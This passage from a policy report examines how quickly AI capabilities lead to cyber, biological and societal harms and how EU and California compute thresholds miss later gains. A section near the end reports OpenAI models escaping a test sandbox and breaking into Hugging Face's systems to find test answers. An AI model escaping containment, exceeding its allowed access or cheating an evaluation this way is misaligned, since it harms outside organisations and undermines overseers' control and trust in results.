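More capable models make such attacks easier, but how much easier depends on which part of the attack is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from *exploit development*, working out how to use a known flaw to make a program misbehave. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

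Some outsiders found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that several tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so anyone who dated the capability from tests of the early version would have underestimated it.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations published more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, which was minor.

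*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI doesn't yet know whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

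Defenders have to find a flaw, write a correction (a *patch*) and install it on every affected machine. AI has sped up the first step far more than the other two. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

Fixes were still slow in late summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public record, out of 26,153 that its models had reported in nearly five months. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421, which is still less than 2% of the total. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws. The total exaggerates the danger, because Claude had rated more than 90% of the findings as serious, while maintainers rated only about half that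 way.

Typical times for each step come from different sources and don't measure quite the same thing, but attackers are clearly ahead.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Attacker starts using the two print-server flaws after they become public | 4 days |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 2 weeks on average |
| Organisations completely fix a flaw, in Verizon's data | 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier |
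| Organisations patch a flaw that attackers are known to use, in Moody's data | 87 days (median) |

The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* includes the Verizon figures and adds that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the rating agency Moody's published its estimate in October 2026.

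Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready may also protect users less than it used to. Software developers usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the public patch existed, using little more than a rumour of what it concerned. According to Ezra and Zhang, attackers tried to exploit two leaked flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, 12 hours before the fix came out.

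So far, none of this has produced the catastrophe some people expected. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer a month after the announcement. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct the models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026). Attackers as well as defenders may therefore lack the skilled staff needed to use the models. Verizon (2026) found that exploited flaws had become the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches, but its data is from 2025 and can't show the effect of the newest models.

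The evidence supports an adoption delay of days to months for ordinary break-ins, but it isn't enough to date an attack that shuts down a country's power supply. Such an attack needs more steps, fewer people want to carry it out, and no public case shows how quickly AI would help them do it.

### Biological misuse

A would-be biological attacker has to keep cells alive, handle equipment and obtain materials, and written advice helps with only part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Most of those tests measured knowledge rather than what a novice could do in a laboratory.

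In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical side in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to carry out tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the procedures. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

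The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, although this difference just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

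Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance.

Participants may have lacked the practical skill needed to make use of the models' help. Both groups considered YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. The models also made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, and a novice may not notice them. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

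The low success rates are only partly reassuring. Nine of the 153 novices (6%) completed the core sequence within eight weeks, and if many people tried, a similar success rate would mean a considerable number succeeded. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and made some tasks easier than in real work. Someone planning an attack would have to manage without this help, so we can infer little from the 6% about how many people could carry out a whole project.

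The effect of AI on the date of a first success can be estimated roughly. Suppose enough people are trying that the first success would take 20 years on average without AI. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average wait falls to about 14 years, and at the upper end of the interval it falls to under eight. If a project has three such stages in a row, and AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at each, the combined factor is about 2.7 and the wait falls to a little over seven years. A modest effect on each task can bring a rare event forward by a decade or more.

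The trial was also too small to settle the question, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Its models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later users may have better models, more practice and tools that automate laboratory work. Each of those changes would shorten the delay, but for now the trial is the best evidence that adoption takes longer for biological misuse than for cyberattacks.

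### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies face almost none of the usual obstacles to adoption, because their staff can use a new model months before anyone else. If AI makes AI research faster, later models arrive sooner, and the training date in the formula becomes earlier for every other harm.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the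 current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The public part of the evidence is an index of test scores. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less closely adapted to such tests.

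Readers can't check METR's main reasons because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

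A doubling of progress would still be a large change. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three, three times the usual amount, to double the total from two units to four.

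Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the amount of work. Tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. After allowing for uncertainty and for new ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra puts the speed-up at very roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

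The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If work counted for only 30% and experiments for 70%, tripling algorithmic progress would take nearly 40 times as much work. An increase that large is hard to believe, so either work counts for more than 30% or AI has accelerated progress by less than METR thinks.

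Suppose a forecaster expects a dangerous capability after four more years of progress at the old rate. If progress stays twice as fast, the capability arrives in two years. At 1.3 times the old rate it takes about three years, and at three times, 16 months. Progress could also accelerate further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this, although Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

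Faster research leaves less time to test each model and prepare for the next, though it is not a harm in itself. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

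### Harms that need many users

Some harms can't happen until people have handed a lot of work or many decisions to AI. Large numbers of workers lose their jobs only after many employers have changed how they operate. A mistake in one model can destabilize the financial system only if many banks rely on that model. People could gradually lose influence over their governments and economies, but only if officials and managers left most decisions to AI.

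For these harms the average adopter matters, and slow adoption does delay them. American workers used AI in 4.1% of their work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the spring of 2026. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half of all hours in roughly seven or eight years, though this projection is crude. The share of decisions that people leave to AI must be lower than the share of hours, because a worker who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has delegated very little.

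Some countries have more time than others. In early 2026, more than half the population used AI in some countries, while Bengio and colleagues thought the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country that adopts late can learn from earlier adopters' mistakes, as British factories did with electricity.

National averages of AI adoption can hide a few institutions that matter more than the rest. An army could let AI choose targets while the country's hospitals still used paper records. An AI company could leave most of its research to its own models, and if those models had harmful aims, the company might lose control of them before most other firms had finished their first AI project. Whether a harm requires wide adoption therefore depends on which organisations would have to delegate to AI for it to happen, and how many of them there are.

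### What published forecasts put a date on

Forecasts of AI often seem to contradict each other because they predict different events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers about two closely related milestones. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do the same for every *occupation* by 2116.

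Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the 69-year gap isn't an adoption delay. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap mainly shows how much the researchers' answers depended on the wording, and neither date is an estimate of when employers would use such machines.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts far earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. By their definition, it arrives roughly when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all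 tasks before 2028.

They published this update five days after METR's assessment, which was their main reason for it. From METR's figures they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
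|---|---|
| Their earlier model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The methods are less independent than they appear, because all of them rely partly on data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate or the staff's reports are too high, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues also wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions.

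The group has often revised its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Frequent revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes, but a government planning for the next five years shouldn't rely on a single update.

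Epoch AI's GATE (2025) is a mathematical model of the whole economy. In the model, investment in chips and better algorithms lets AI do a growing share of tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. GATE can show how fast the economy might grow if firms used AI as soon as it could do the work affordably. It is not designed to predict how long a hospital or a bank would take to reorganise, so its dates for broad economic effects are better read as the earliest those effects might arrive.

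Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the largest effects to take decades, are forecasting adoption. Someone could agree with them about hospitals and with Lifland and colleagues about AI companies without contradiction. The two groups disagree about whether AI that outperformed experts at nearly everything would shorten the adoption delay, for example by running new firms that compete with the old ones.

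None of these forecasts gives the date of a cyberattack or an epidemic. To estimate that date, a forecaster has to start with when AI gains the relevant capability, which may be long before it can do every task, and add the time it would take people who would misuse the capability to adopt it.

### Time to adapt

Even when an attack needs only one person, society may have some time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that a capability first appears in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later, as costs fall. She calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*. Trying to restrict the capability permanently would probably fail and would require intrusive controls, so Toner recommends using the buffer to make society more resilient.

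The buffer may be short, since better algorithms alone can cut the training compute needed for a given result by 90% in one to two years. It may already be ending for cyberattacks. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict powerful offensive capabilities to well-meaning users.

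*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparations by when they take effect. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it once it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards. In the model M example, the company that runs the model could block the criminal's account. If that failed, the hospital could still keep the intruder out of its most important systems. If that failed too, good backups could allow it to treat patients again within hours. None of these measures requires predicting exactly which model the criminal will use.

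All this helps only if defenders adopt their protections as fast as attackers adopt the capability. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to protect nearly every target, while an attacker needs only one success. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use a program with a newly published flaw. A patch is available immediately, and installation times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 87 days, as in Moody's data.

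| Time since the patch became available | Hospitals still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 4 days | 97% |
| 9 weeks | 61% |
| 87 days | 50% |
| 9½ months | 10% |

An attacker who starts after four days, like the one who attacked the print servers, can still get into nearly all the hospitals. If the hospitals had a nine-week head start, like the one Anthropic gave its partners with Mythos Preview, more than half would still be open to attack. The last hospital would take about two and a half years on average to install the patch, much longer than a typical hospital, while the first attacker would start much sooner than a typical attacker.

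Defenders can be much faster when they control what has to change. Companies that used an Anthropic security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as differential access, where selected defenders get a capability before others do. This favours large software companies, which can then protect their customers, but customers such as small hospitals still have to install the updates.

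For this reason, measures that don't depend on every defender acting are especially valuable. A software company can install updates automatically on its customers' machines. The few companies that make DNA to order can screen those orders, which creates a shared obstacle for every would-be biological attacker who can't make DNA without them. In the 1,000-actor example, a shared obstacle was the only change that delayed the first actor by ten years, and it worked only as long as nobody could get round it.

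## What compute thresholds count and what they miss

Few companies can pay for the largest AI training runs, so lawmakers have used the size of a training run to choose which AI developers to watch. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California at 10^26. Neither law counts what users do with a model afterwards, so a model can gain a dangerous ability without getting any closer to either threshold.

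### Training compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should trigger closer scrutiny of a model, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the results should determine what its developer must do next. They would leave most everyday uses of AI, such as a bank's loan decisions, to other laws.

Their main reason is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and people can do more harm with a more capable model. Such a rule would also be hard for developers to evade. A developer could lower a model's score on one test without making it less useful, but cutting its training compute usually makes the whole model worse.

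A developer can calculate total training compute before training begins, from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. For example, a company that plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens will need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. The government can then require protection against theft during training. A capability test comes too late for that, because it needs a finished or partly finished model. Companies that rent out chips can also confirm the total from their usage records, without seeing the developer's data or weights.

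A high compute threshold exempts small organisations. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates assume that a chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second costs $1.80 an hour. At full speed, 10^26 FLOP would take 28 million chip-hours and cost $50 million, and 10^25 FLOP would cost $5 million. Real chips run well below full speed, so actual costs are higher. Most universities and start-ups stay under both thresholds without having to prove anything to a regulator, although this will change as chips get cheaper.

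Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. A fixed compute threshold will therefore eventually miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has such capabilities if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it against theft. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that about 20 models were above this threshold at the end of 2024.

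The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

The word "cumulative" matters for models trained on text written by other models. According to Epoch AI, the EU counts the compute used to generate that text, but the 2023 American order did not.

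Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

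California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

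Californian officials can't change the compute threshold on their own. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General make rules, but the final version only has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The department's annual reports begin in 2027. The text of the law, published in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

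SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, also sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

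All these state laws took their threshold from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. As of April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold, but one appeared to exceed the biological one.

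The order was vague about training after pre-training. Epoch AI reads it as adding pre-training and post-training compute, while Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. If it didn't, a developer could have pre-trained a model to just below 10^26 FLOP and then fine-tuned it without crossing the threshold. California's definition closes this gap for developers who keep training their own models.

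### Four test cases

Two invented examples show how the EU and California rules apply. A large model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is above both compute thresholds, and an older model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below both.

| Case | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes the large model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP | No developer's duties for the customer | Probably none for the customer |
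| A small model learns from the large one, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the line | Below the line |
| A programmer writes new agent software for the older model | Still below the line | Still below the line |
| A user gives the older model 100 times the usual inference compute | Still below the line | Still below the line |

A customer who fine-tunes a model using 0.1% of its original training compute falls far short of the one-third that would make the customer a developer under the Commission's guidelines. It makes sense not to treat a shop as a developer for training a model on its product catalogue. But a similar amount of training could remove the model's safeguards, and the guidelines treat both cases the same way.

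California sets no minimum size for a modification. The customer's version totals 2.002 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is still a frontier model. However, the law appears to define a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or plans to use, which would exclude this customer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was more explicit. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

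The original developer can also fine-tune its model. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to write into their safety frameworks their own criteria for when they have changed a model enough to publish a new transparency report.

Suppose a large model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP generates training examples for a small model. Generating the examples takes 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 5 × 10^24. Even counting both, the total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is below the European threshold and far below California's. The small model would exceed both thresholds if the law also counted the compute used to train the large model.

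Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can save up to about 90% of the compute needed to train a new one. On that estimate, the small model could match a model that would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, five times the European threshold. They point out that the AI Act does not settle whether such reuse counts toward the threshold when the teacher model is itself below it.

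New York's legislators had tried to deal with this problem. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the state's RAISE Act went beyond California's approach and covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. In the version that passed in June 2025, this clause applied to models distilled from a larger one.

As with model M, **new agent software for an old model** adds nothing to its training compute, however much it improves the model. The Commission could designate such a model as a systemic risk, but someone would first have to show the Commission what the model can do with the software.

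An improvement of this kind is more likely to be noticed if the model was already above a threshold, because its developer then has a continuing duty to assess risks and, in California, to keep its safety framework up to date. The developer of a model just below the threshold has no such duty, so the threshold also affects who looks for new abilities after release.

**More inference compute.** Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, they think using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. On suitable tasks, the older model could therefore perform like one trained with 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds, but neither rule counts the extra inference compute.

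California counts the computation used when a developer has a model write a million long solutions during reinforcement learning, but not when customers have the finished model write the same number. This difference is hard to avoid in a rule that applies before release, because nobody knows at that point how much inference compute users will buy.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a loophole called *model expansion*, in which a developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it and continues training. They estimate that this uses 20 to 76% less compute than training from scratch. A model that would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch might need between 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, so it could fall above or below California's threshold.

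These estimates show how large the loopholes might be, but they are too rough to convert one kind of compute into another.

### The same total, different abilities

In 2025, Epoch AI raised three objections to current thresholds in an article written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome because it trains models that these laws cover, but the objections rest largely on published results.

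One objection is that some kinds of training improve a model far more per FLOP than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions, and o1, which the article assumes OpenAI built from GPT-4o, scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The reasoning training behind these gains probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, so the two models would look almost identical if measured by total training compute.

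Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example, because the article compares the same model at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the extra training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. The model's answers also became longer, but this was a result of the training.

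A second objection is that developers use a lot of compute outside the stages that regulators usually count. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text written by GPT-4o, and generating such text took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Developers also train *reward models*, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The attempts are useful only if the scores are good, but the total does not include the compute used to build the reward model.

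Counting all the compute that contributed to a model would create new problems. Suppose a developer uses a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP to produce 40 small models. Adding the teacher's full training compute to each would put all 40 above both thresholds, even a model that only sorts email. Dividing it equally would add just 5 × 10^24 FLOP to each, even though each model benefited from all of the teacher's training.

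The third objection concerns improvements made after training, such as agent software and longer thinking. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, an Anthropic product that makes a Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to outside tools and data.

Even so, the article does not recommend abandoning compute thresholds. The most advanced capabilities will probably still appear first in models that use a lot of compute, and a regulator may only need a threshold to identify which models deserve a closer look. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position and differs mainly on how many dangerous models a threshold will miss.

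Some risks depend little on whether a model is the most capable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that lets such a model read its email might be at greater risk than one that uses a larger, better-protected model.

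### How much compute the leading models use

When California passed SB 53 in 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP but that other large developers would soon pass that threshold. In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tended to overestimate how much compute the company used. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many had taken considerably less.

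McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore stayed under 10^26 FLOP even with post-training counted.

Shortly before that statement, Kaplan (2026) made another unusual disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a record of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argued that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, because AI is making the developer's research more productive.

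Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心, since companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A company could run 1,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each to find a better method, for a total of 10^27 FLOP, and then train its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under California's rule, only the 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count towards the threshold for that model, if none of the experiments were part of its training.

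McCandlish did not name the models or give a figure for each. The statement covered only "most" of them, so the largest could still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also did not make clear whether the totals include the compute used to generate text with other models or to train any teacher model.

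Nesov's own estimates show how uncertain such figures are. He had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of its Opus 4 models, but McCandlish's statement pointed to a much lower total. One possible explanation he considered was the precision of the numbers used in training. Chips can perform several times as many operations per second with less precise numbers, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different totals. California's law counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

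The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has put the training compute of leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. That is at least ten times the figure for most of the year's Claude models, but both figures could be right if they describe different models. A group of 100,000 chips, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, could reach 10^27 FLOP in nearly four months of uninterrupted work. The largest runs could therefore be that big, though OpenAI has not published a total. Sacks's figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement if it is meant to describe frontier models in general.

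A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be at five times the European threshold but only half of California's. Anthropic has probably trained another model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which would make it a frontier developer in California and require it to publish a safety framework. But the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report before release, would not apply to this model, even if it were the best in the world at finding security flaws.

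Critics of SB 53 worried that companies would deliberately stay just below 10^26 FLOP or the revenue limit, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. McCandlish's statement is not evidence of this, because any developer has good reason to train a model as cheaply as it can, and Anthropic has been calling for a lower threshold since June 2026. The statement supports Anthropic's argument, but a lower threshold would also bring more of the company's models under the law. The statement does suggest that a developer who wanted to avoid California's threshold would have to give up less than Heim and Koessler expected in 2024.

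Better methods could soon put more developers in that position. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a new model of the same quality would then take about 10^26. backslashN worried about international agreements that monitor large groups of chips, since a smaller group might be enough to train a dangerous model in secret. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody knows.

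### An incident that compute did not exclude

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. The company was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally prevent this. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

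Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test.

SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. State officials said OpenAI did not have to report this break-in because it did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running, according to KQED. Lowering the law's compute threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, or even to zero, would therefore not have made a break-in without such harm reportable.

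In November 2026 California published recommendations for a stronger law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Among other changes, the state's advisers want companies to report more kinds of incident and baseline standards to apply to all AI companies. The first change would address the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The second would reach developers whose models never cross a compute threshold.

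## Ways to make triggers allow for later capability

A *trigger* is the condition that brings a developer's legal duties into force. The simplest trigger is a fixed amount of training compute, but that amount doesn't change as people improve finished models and developers get more capability from each FLOP. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, count other computation too, or base the trigger on the company or the model's abilities instead. In late 2026, some AI companies also began to discuss limits on development itself.

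### A lower threshold with a safety margin

A regulator can work backwards from the level it considers dangerous:

threshold = *D* / (*E* × *A*^*t*)

*D* is the training compute at which a model built with today's methods would be dangerous without any enhancement. *E* is the compute-equivalent gain that later enhancements may add, *A* is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and *t* is the number of years until the regulator next revises the threshold. Suppose danger is expected at 10^27 FLOP, enhancements may add a factor of 10, and algorithms improve threefold a year for two years. The threshold is then

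10^27 / (10 × 3^2) = 10^27 / 90 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

This is close to the European threshold, but the match means little because each of the four inputs is a guess. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Divide by | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Enhancements add a factor of 2 | 18 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Enhancements add a factor of 100 | 900 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
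| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| The regulator revises the number after six months | 17 | 5.8 × 10^25 |
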